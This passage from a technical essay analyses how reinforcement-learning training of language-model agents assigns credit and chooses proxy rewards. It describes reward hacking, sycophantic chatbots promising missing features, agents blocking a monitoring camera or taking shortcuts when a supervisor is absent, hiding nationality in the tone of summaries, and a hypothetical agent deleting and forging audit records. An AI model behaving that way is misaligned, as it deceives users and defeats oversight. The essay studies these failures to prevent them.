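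However, h must be estimated. The original method trains a second model for this, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses the practical difficulties of using the ratio in a policy-gradient algorithm. In the migration, the informative outcome occurs in only one attempt in ten, so the estimate depends on very few cases.

If the agent always deletes the records, none of these methods can trace the loss to the deletion. The agent has to try something else first. Until then, the predicted return is 0 both before and after step 40, so temporal-difference learning and RUDDER assign the step no credit. The hindsight ratio is 1 for every outcome, as it would be if the command had no effect. Monte Carlo methods compare each attempt with an average over attempts that all deleted the records.

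### Comparing attempts at the same task

Many language-model agents now learn without a value function. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain that training one as large as the agent itself takes a lot of memory and can be unstable, and that its predictions are badly biased when rewards are sparse and tasks long. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, replaces it with a comparison. The agent attempts the same task several times, and attempt i receives the credit

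Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where Rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every step of the attempt gets the same credit.

If four of eight attempts at the migration delete the records and an auditor catches one of those four, the other seven attempts all score 1. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 1.65.

| Attempts | Reward | Credit on each of the 400 steps |
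|---|---|---|
| 1 shortcut, caught | −4 | −2.65 |
| 3 shortcuts, not caught | 1 | +0.38 |
| 4 careful | 1 | +0.38 |

GRPO penalises all 400 steps of the caught attempt, including 399 that did no harm, and rewards the deletion in the three attempts where it went uncaught. Overall, it still favours keeping the records. The deletion receives +0.38 three times and −2.65 once, for a total of −1.51, while keeping the records receives a total of +1.51. A command that appears in all eight attempts receives a total of zero. But the credits cancel only when the same command appears in the same context, and most steps in a long task differ in wording or order from one attempt to the next.

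The result also depends on luck. There is a 41% chance that auditors catch none of the four shortcut attempts. If the four careful attempts also pass, all eight score the same and the agent learns nothing from the group. In about 14% of groups like this one, auditors catch no shortcuts but at least one careful attempt fails its tests, so the agent learns to delete.

Dividing by σ hides the size of a loss as well. Whenever one attempt scores below seven equal ones, it gets −2.65, whether it lost 1 unit or 5,000. A failed test therefore counts as much as a caught deletion. With the original numbers GRPO still discourages deletion on average, because auditors catch 20% of deletions and only 10% of careful attempts fail. Now suppose auditors asked in only one case out of 20 and the loss was 20 units. The average loss would be the same, but in groups split evenly between the two routes, GRPO would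 on average favour deletion. This is a serious weakness for rare, severe harms, and splitting the credit more finely among the steps wouldn't cure it. (Some trainers leave out the division.)

### Step-level credit in 2026

Researchers have proposed many ways to give the steps of an attempt different amounts of credit while keeping the group comparison. A common starting point is GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025), which finds situations that several attempts reached and compares what happened after each action taken there.

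Tan and colleagues' HCAPO applies hindsight credit to language models without training a second model. The trainer adds the successful result to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action in the finished attempt. HCAPO divides that probability by the average over the attempt, multiplies the ratio by the return, standardises the product, and adds it to the GRPO credit.

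The division compares step 40 with other steps, whereas the original ratio compares it with what the agent would ordinarily do at step 40. A routine command can score above 1 just because it is predictable. HCAPO also sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful attempts, so the three lucky shortcuts would keep their +0.38 even if the model scored the deletion as harmful. If a failed attempt scores 0, multiplying by the return gives all of its steps the same score.

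In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) show that if every action has a predictable immediate effect and the task ends in success or failure, the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. Their method assigns credit without querying the model. It merges identical situations across a group of attempts into a graph, estimates the chance of success at each point, and credits each step with the change in the logarithm of that chance.

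In the eight attempts above, the chance of success is 7/8 before step 40 and 3/4 after a deletion, a ratio of 0.86. After keeping the records, the ratio is 1.14. GraphHCA could therefore find the deletion from a single group if the attempts were in exactly the same situation just before it. If only one attempt passes through a situation, the step taken there gets no credit of its own and only the GRPO part remains.

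GraphHCA's published settings would cause another problem in a long task, so a trainer would have to change them. The method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 0.95 for every remaining step and raises any result below 0.01 to 0.01. All estimates made 90 or more steps from the end are therefore 0.01, which leaves no differences between them for the method to credit. Step 40 is in this range because it is 360 steps from the end.

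GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixes two kinds of credit:

Aₜ = (1 − λₜ) × (credit for the attempt) + λₜ × (credit for the step).

The weight λₜ is 0.5 + 0.25cₜ, up to a maximum of 1, where cₜ measures how surprising the agent's response was relative to its other responses in the same attempt. Uncertain moments are often real decisions, and a test on 64 situations supported this idea, since the agent was more likely to act differently on a second try where cₜ was higher. In the migration, however, the weight strongly favors step 40's individual credit only while the agent is still uncertain about deleting the records. Once it deletes them consistently, the response is no longer surprising, and the weight shifts back towards the credit for the whole attempt.

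These methods have been tested on the same two benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and in WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. The table gives success rates for agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: new method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
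| HCAPO | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| GACA | 77.6% | 98.2% | 66.1% | 83.6% |

The gains over GRPO are large, but GRPO's own score on WebShop differs by 9.3 points between the tables, more than HCAPO's gain of 7.7. The gains over other step-level methods are smaller. HCAPO beat GiGPO by 0.6 points on ALFWorld, and GraphHCA beat the next-best method by 2.8 points on ALFWorld and 0.4 on WebShop.

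The scores for competing methods come from other papers, and each of GACA's ALFWorld scores comes from three evaluations of a single trained model. GACA's internal comparisons are more convincing. With a smaller model on ALFWorld, GACA reached 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture and 88.5% when the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps. The evaluation also used short tasks, with at most 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop.

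*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) deals with longer searches. When the agent's context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied critical evidence. The algorithm then compares these citations across the attempts in the group. It increases the credit for a turn if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite it, and increases the penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones do. If both successful and failed attempts cite the turn, the algorithm makes no adjustment.

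On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step questions that require searching documents, Self-Credit scored 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.4% for the best competing method and 33.3% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 40.6%, 32.1% and 27.7%, respectively. The test has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over the best competing method is about five questions with the larger model and seven with the smaller one. With another model, Self-Credit also led the best competing method by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two tests of web research.

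The penalty for repeated failures contributed most to these results. Without it, the larger model's score fell from 47.0% to 34.9%. The rule works well for searches that reliably fail, but badly for a harm like the migration's, which occurs one time in five. If all four shortcut attempts cite the deletion, the penalty applies only if an auditor catches all four, which has a probability of 0.16%. The conditions for extra credit hold 41% of the time, and the extra credit takes effect whenever a careful attempt also fails its tests.

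*TreeHCA* (2026) offers a more direct check by looking for a turn after which success became less likely, returning to the moment before it, and having the agent try alternatives. A trainer could copy the database as it stood after step 39, run both commands many times, and compare the audits. Everything before step 40 would be identical, so most of the false leads would disappear. This method seems the most promising of the group for the migration, though the trainer must be able to restore the environment and run every branch through to the audit.

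### Rewarding steps that look like progress

A trainer can add rewards for individual steps instead of dividing up the final reward. A process reward model is a separate model that scores each step, for example by how much the step advances the task. Tan and colleagues object that such models need expensive human labels, absorb noise from those labels, and may not work well on unfamiliar tasks.

In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action, which it can use to choose the action. The trainer converts each positive assessment into a reward of 0.1, each neutral one into 0 and each negative one into −0.1, then adds these to the reward for the result. With a 4-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld rose from 86.7% with GRPO to 91.4% when the agent wrote assessments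 that didn't affect its reward, and to 96.9% when they did. On WebShop, success rose from 71.9% to 77.3% with the assessments alone and to 78.1% with the added rewards, so most of that gain came from writing the assessments.

The main risk is that the agent learns to do whatever looks like progress. Deleting old records may look like useful tidying, and a scorer without information about the audit would reward it immediately. Small rewards also add up over a long task. At +0.1 per step, they total 4 units after 40 steps and 40 units after 400, while the penalty for a caught deletion is only 5. On a benchmark with a limit of 50 steps, they can't total more than 5.

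Wang and colleagues recognise that their rewards can pull the agent away from the real objective. They leave these rewards out for the first 40 training updates, phase them in over the next 10, and fade them out between updates 70 and 80, so the agent finishes training on the result alone. This limits the damage only if the remaining training is long enough to undo any bad behaviour the agent has learned.

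There is a known way to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this works if each added reward equals the change in some score of the situation:

added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, these changes add up to the score at the end minus the score at the start. If the end score is the same for every attempt, the agent can't earn more by repeatedly appearing to make progress, because any extra rise in the score is offset by an equal fall. The guarantee applies to the reward the trainer started with, even if that reward is bad.

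Unlike the methods that divide up the result, a step scorer can penalise the deletion at step 40 without waiting for an audit, provided it has information about why audit records matter. A human overseer could similarly refuse to approve the command. If the scorer lacks that information, a later test may miss the problem too. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-level signals used in training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

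### Better credit for the wrong reward

Suppose the episode again ends at hour 8, before any audit, so that deleting the records earns 0.1 more than keeping them. If the agent still deletes half the time, accurate temporal-difference predictions give deleting the records +0.05 every time and keeping them −0.05. A method that credits every step with the final return needs about 36 attempts on each route to distinguish the same advantage from noise. The agent therefore learns the shortcut faster with better credit assignment. RUDDER's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the best policies under the reward RUDDER receives, and here the best policy is to delete the records.

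Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether finer-grained credit assignment eliminates reward hacking. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments from 2017, into text. Some of these environments have two scores, an observed reward that trains the agent and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In one called Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that the observed reward penalises only while a supervisor is present. The hidden score penalises crossing it whether or not the supervisor is there.

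They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. Before training, the models did badly on both scores and showed no such gap between them. Training raised the observed reward sharply, while the hidden score stayed near zero for the smaller models. The 14-billion-parameter model did better, with about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score, but it still used the shortcut. Switching from GRPO to GiGPO, which gives step-level credit, left the pattern unchanged. So did prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past actions, and a mild bonus for varied output. (A stronger bonus made the models incoherent.)

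GiGPO didn't help in Island Navigation either, where the models learned to walk into the water because they lost fewer points by dying early than by wandering. But that environment has only one score, so only Absent Supervisor provides evidence on reward hacking in this comparison. Çağatan and Zhao didn't try GiGPO on Boat Race, where the agent collects reward by stepping back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. They thought GRPO's coarse credit made this failure worse, because an attempt that nearly finishes a lap gets much the same signal as one that exploits the tile from the start. Finer credit might have helped there if the agent ever attempted a lap.

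They attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarding route at once, and they settle on it before discovering the safe one, so GiGPO has no alternative to compare it with. That is plausible for Boat Race, where completing laps would also earn more observed reward. It can't be the whole explanation for Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is away. An agent that had tried both routes would have good reason to take the shortcut, and finer credit assignment would only make the difference in reward clearer.

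## Choosing a proxy when the result comes too late

The audit happens on day 180, so a trainer who waited for it would get about two rounds of training a year. To train more often, the trainer has to reward a proxy, something measurable sooner that stands in for the company's eventual loss.

| What the trainer rewards | Example in the migration | When the reward is ready |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's immediate approval | A manager's rating of the agent's final report | Hour 8 |
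| An early measure that has predicted the late result before | The share of old records that still open after the move | Hour 8 |
| A simulated result | The loss after a simulated half-year with a simulated auditor | Soon after hour 8 |
| An overseer's forecast | A judgement of how each command will affect the company | As the agent works |
| The real result | The company's actual loss | Day 180 |

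### Immediate approval

Many chatbots learn from approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The feedback comes quickly because people usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends, before anyone has acted on the advice.

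Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what this does when the value of the advice depends on what the user does with it. Their three settings were an online shop, a restaurant recommendation service and an adviser on online courses. In each conversation, a simulated customer has three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the lowest price. After the conversation, the customer chooses one option or none.

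The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the rater, and it supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. The researchers measured how well the customer really did with the formula

U is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid.

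If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

As training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Utility is 0 for a customer who buys nothing and negative only for one who buys something that doesn't meet their requirement, so at least 71% of the customers must have made such a purchase.

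The chatbots had learned to promise features that the products lacked. One chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its product list didn't specify that set's resolution, and the customer bought it. This chatbot had learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. DPO did slightly less damage than PPO, with an average utility of −0.51. Utility also fell in the restaurant and course settings while satisfaction rose.

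OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could tell something was wrong. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. Its answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

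OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, it acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) attributed the problem to several changes combined in one update. Each had looked beneficial on its own, and one added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably made the shift worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

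OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither explanation reports a training run with only the thumbs signal removed. The case is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the shopping experiment, which changed only the feedback. But it shows how a check can miss a proxy's flaws when it relies on the same proxy. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures that included their thumbs ratings, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

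In the migration, a manager might rate the agent's final report at hour 8. If the agent reported that all tests had passed and that it had cleared out obsolete data, the manager would probably give the report a good rating. The agent would learn to write reports that managers like, whether or not the records still existed.

### Early measures with a track record

A trainer can instead look at past cases to find an early measure that predicted the late result. Statisticians call this a surrogate. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure as a surrogate for the risk of a stroke. The surrogate index, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed in 2019, combines several early measures. The researcher uses old data to estimate the expected long-term result Y for each combination of early measures S, and then compares a new policy with the current one:

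estimated long-term effect = average of E[Y | S] under the new policy − average of E[Y | S] under the current policy.

The estimate is correct if the new policy affects the long-term result only through the early measures, and if they still predict the result as they did in the old data.

Vickie Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix*. For 1,098 variants of the service, they compared the conclusions from an index based on 14 days of data with those from the effects measured on day 63. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but agreement is easy when neither shows an effect. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results, the index identified only 65% to 79%.

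The researchers applied the index to finished experiments. Their result doesn't cover a system that trains for months to raise the index, and such a system may find ways to raise it that never appeared in the old data. Suppose the number of rows in the audit tables predicted audit losses very well in past migrations, because engineers who keep the rows usually keep their contents. An agent whose reward depends on the row count could keep every row and blank out the contents.

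### Simulated results

Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) as an alternative to immediate approval. In RLHS, the rater sees a simulated result before giving a judgement.

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, produces the outcome. For example, the television arrives and turns out not to have 8K resolution.
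3. The rater, who now knows the outcome, compares this conversation with one from another shop.
4. The chatbot trains on these comparisons in the same way as with immediate approval.

With partial hindsight, the rater learns only how the chosen product turned out, while with oracle hindsight, the rater gets all the information about the outcome.

The simulation removes the incentive to mislead because the chatbot's words can change what the customer expects but not what the product does. If the chatbot says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer might be 95% sure that it does. A television with 8K is worth 1 to this customer and one without it is worth −1, so the purchase looks worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Immediate approval rewards the chatbot for that expectation. Suppose the world model, based on the product list, gives the television a 10% chance of having 8K. The simulated purchase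 is then worth 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 on average, however convincing the chatbot's claim is.

In symbols, the two kinds of feedback are

immediate approval: E[U | what the customer believes],
hindsight: E[U | what the world model predicts].

The chatbot still affects the hindsight score through what the customer buys, as advice is meant to. For this to be its only influence, the trainer must keep the chatbot's claims away from the world model, for instance by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model can still be wrong. If it gave the same television a 60% chance of having 8K, the chatbot would earn 0.20 on average for selling a set that might well lack it. But the mistake wouldn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so training wouldn't reward the chatbot for distorting the facts.

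With partial hindsight, the PPO-trained chatbot's average utility rose from −0.71 to +0.18, while satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41. Utility was still +0.12 when the small chatbot's own model replaced the much larger one as the world model. Hindsight training also modestly improved honesty on other tasks. On one set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate approval in the shop, and 0.50 after hindsight training there.

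Liang and colleagues then tested two of their shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement for a product, asked a chatbot about it and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot straight away, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained with hindsight |
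|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a trainer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The differences after the outcome were large and statistically significant. But the chatbots' replies were scripted, and no one spent their own money, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a real loss months later.

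Predicting the outcome was also easy in these experiments, because it depended mostly on a product list. Even so, partial hindsight missed a false claim in one conversation. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought that model, which met the requirement, so the rater couldn't know that the chatbot had hidden a cheaper option. The purchase scored 0.81 on the utility formula. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the other dishwasher.

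The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

When γ is below 1, each extra step multiplies this limit by γ. The formula gives no limit when γ = 1, as in the migration. A simulation that stopped on day 90 would miss the audit.

The trainer can repeat a simulated half-year, which is a clear advantage over a real one. After one deletion, the loss from the audit has a standard deviation of 2 units. Averaging the loss over 100 simulated half-years that start from the same database reduces this to 0.2, so the penalty would no longer depend on whether an auditor happened to call.

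The simulation is harder to keep independent with an agent than with a chatbot, because the simulator needs to know the state of the database, which the agent has spent eight hours changing. If the agent left a note saying that the deleted records were duplicates, a world model given the note might predict no loss. The trainer should therefore give the simulator the original database and the list of commands, but not the agent's explanations. This prevents the agent from using its explanations to raise its score, but its commands can still affect the result in ways that the simulated auditor misses.

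### An overseer's forecast

An overseer can also judge an action before anyone knows what it leads to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

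r(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets foresight from the overseer instead of from later rewards. This also separates MONA from the usual way of training with step-by-step reward models, in which the algorithm still passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, Farquhar and colleagues' term for an agent earning a high return from an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. For example, an agent might disable a check at one step and exploit its absence at a later one. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the plan. If disabling the check doesn't look useful, the agent gets no approval for it, and the reward from the later step isn't credited to the earlier one.

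Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and that thing can affect the agent's reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation, which affects the one after that, and so on to the final reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current action, so by the theorem the agent has no incentive to control them.

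However, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad command look useful. The theorem also requires the overseer to judge each action before seeing what it leads to. It covers only the incentives that this training creates, so a model might still carry out a multi-step hack because of something it learned earlier.

In the migration, an overseer could judge the deletion at step 40 by adding its benefit at the tests to its expected cost at an audit. With p as the chance that an auditor asks for the records, the approval would be

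0.1 − 5p.

This is negative if p is above 2%. The true value is 20%, so an overseer who guessed 4% would still discourage the deletion. An overseer who had never thought about audits but knew that deletion helped with the tests would encourage it. An overseer who knew about neither would give the deletion no approval, so the agent would have no incentive to choose it.

#### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode lasted two steps. Both methods used the same rewards there, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the reward for the second.

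In the programming environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The score for the code depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test used a list that was already in order, and its code simply returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the training reward but much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was already good at these problems, and they think this affected what it learned.)

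In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. In the artificial data, the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. The agent got 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by learning to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones and using the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed near 0.4.

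Camera Dropbox, the third environment, has more steps. The agent moves around a 4×4 grid and is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode once it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The ordinary agent learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in only one box. MONA also worked when training began with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, so it can undo the behaviour as well as prevent it.

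These results support the theorem in small environments built to give the agent an incentive to misbehave. But the forecasts in Camera Dropbox were unusually good, because the researchers calculated them from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Even quite noisy forecasts worked there if the agent could also look a suitable number of steps ahead. The forecasts in the other two environments were cruder, but the plans there had only two steps. The researchers also tried an auction environment, but ordinary training never produced lasting collusion there, so they couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

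#### What MONA costs

Training with MONA means giving up good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform an expert. If the forecasts of how well an expert would do after each action are accurate, the agent should do at least as well as the expert.

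The trainer also has to choose what counts as a step. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so a harmful plan that fits into one script could get through. Smaller steps are easier to judge but mean more work for the overseer. In a 400-step migration, someone or something would have to make 400 forecasts.

Because MONA reduces performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They thought developers should monitor those systems for reward hacking and correct it when they found it. They intended MONA mainly for much more capable systems, whose misbehaviour people might fail to notice.

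#### A follow-up with learned forecasts

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined whether a learned model could replace the near-perfect overseer. He first confirmed the original comparison from Farquhar and colleagues' released data, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent hacked the reward by blocking the camera and scoring twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

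Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict the probabilities of intended behaviour and hacking, and used the difference as the approval. His best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, and he points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The agent had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of his results came from single runs, so it is still unclear whether MONA works with a learned overseer.

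His classifiers also had to be trained on examples of hacking, so this approach gives up one of MONA's main advantages, that nobody has to be able to recognise a hack.

### Hindsight or foresight

Liang and colleagues want the rater to know the result because an agent can manipulate a forecast, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to keep results out of the approval because an agent can manipulate those too. In discussing Liang and colleagues' work, Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight is safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. But they acknowledge that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy, which takes only a single step, and they would rely on other methods for that, such as better tools for human overseers.

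Their main evidence against hindsight comes from the loan environment. Instead of asking for a forecast, they gave each summary to a separate model that was no longer being trained, had it decide on the loan, and used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the other model picked up on the tone and scored better. Looking only one step ahead didn't prevent this, because the approval depended on what happened next.

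I think these results are compatible because the two experiments rewarded different kinds of outcome. In the shop, the outcome was whether customers got what they needed, so it was safe to reward. In the loan environment, the highest-scoring decisions were those that matched nationality, which the designer wanted to avoid. Showing the rater a result helps if the trainer wants that result and the agent can't fake it, but if the agent can fake it, hindsight teaches it to.

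The migration can go either way. Suppose the agent deletes the records at step 40 and later discovers that it can generate convincing replacements. The tests always pass, and the company loses 5 units only if an auditor asks for the records and notices the forgery. If auditors notice a fraction d of forgeries, the average balance is

1 − 0.2 × 5 × d = 1 − d.

Keeping the real records earns 0.9, so forgery earns more if auditors catch fewer than one fake in ten, whether the audit is real or simulated. A longer episode would make this worse by giving the agent time to learn the whole plan. With MONA, an overseer who saw a command to generate old audit records would presumably refuse to approve it. Even if the overseer missed it, the later success of the forgery wouldn't make the deletion at step 40 any more attractive.

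Foresight has the opposite weakness. Suppose the agent removes a database index, a structure that speeds up searches, and nobody remembers that the company's quarterly report depends on it. The command looks like sensible cleanup, so the overseer approves it. A simulation that replayed last year's work on the database without the index would reveal the problem the first time the report ran.

I would therefore use simulated results for harms the trainer can reproduce by replaying past work, such as slow searches, broken reports and missing customer records. I would use forecasts for commands that destroy evidence or affect the checks themselves, such as deleting audit data, editing logs or changing who has access. Immediate approval is enough for things a person can fully judge right away, such as whether the final report is clear. A surrogate suits a company with hundreds of past migrations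 to learn from, as long as it keeps checking that the early measure still predicts the late result.

If the methods are combined so that a simulated audit contributes to the reward for step 40, the agent again has an incentive to forge. An overseer's penalty could outweigh that incentive, but only if the overseer recognised what the agent was doing, and MONA was meant to remove the need for that. One solution is to have the overseer alone score the sensitive commands and count simulated results only towards the others.

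Real results are still useful when they come too late to serve as rewards. A company could follow a sample of migrations to day 180 and use the results to improve its simulator and its overseers' forecasts. An overseer who guessed that the chance of an audit was 1% would approve the deletion, but after a few dozen real cases would know that the chance is closer to 20%. Real outcomes would then have some influence on training again, though much more slowly than if each agent were rewarded for its own audit. If agents were already forging records successfully, the follow-up would show few losses, and the overseers would learn the wrong lesson too.

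## Working out which goal the training taught

Even if the trainer has found a good proxy and the reward is right for every training job, the agent may still have learned a wrong goal. This can happen if the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same commands in every training job, and so earn the same reward.

Anyone who reads the logs afterwards runs into the same problem. If A and B are two goals the agent might have, Bayes' rule gives

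P(A | logs) / P(B | logs) = P(A) / P(B) × P(logs | A) / P(logs | B).

When both goals lead to the same commands, the last fraction is 1, so the logs of ten thousand more jobs don't change the odds.

The reward can distinguish two goals only if the agent encounters a situation where they lead to different actions and the trainer includes the consequences of that difference in the reward. The trainer may leave out a harm that appears late, even if the agent has encountered such a situation.

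Researchers call the resulting error goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an agent trained on a misspecified reward can also have this problem.

### Three goals that fit the migration

Suppose the agent trained only on practice databases with no old audit records and no faulty tests, and the trainer cut off slow attempts and scored them 0. In these jobs, the quickest sequence of commands also passed the tests and left the data intact. The agent could have learned to pass the tests, to finish fast or to keep the company's data sound, and its training record would look the same in each case. These goals would lead to different actions only in a situation unlike those in training.

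| New situation | Pass the tests | Finish fast | Keep the data sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old audit records that take an hour to copy and sometimes make the tests fail | Deletes them | Deletes them | Keeps them |
| A faulty test that rejects customers' names if they contain accents | Strips the accents | Hands over the database with the test failing | Keeps the accents and reports the test |
| An optional hour-long check that catches errors the tests would also catch | Runs it | Skips it | Runs it |

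The error that stays hidden longest is the one closest to what the trainer measured. If an agent's goal is to finish fast, some of its tests fail, which reveals the error at hour 8. If its goal is to pass the tests, its results are perfect until an auditor or a customer complains.

More varied practice helps only if the reward also covers the result that the variety was meant to expose, and otherwise it can backfire. Suppose the trainer adds audit records to 20 of 1,000 practice databases. If the agent deletes all of those records, about four audits will go badly by day 180, but none will by hour 8. If the reward counts only results up to hour 8, those 20 jobs would teach the agent to delete the records, since deletion earns 0.1 more on average.

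### The first experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small video games with correct rewards. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

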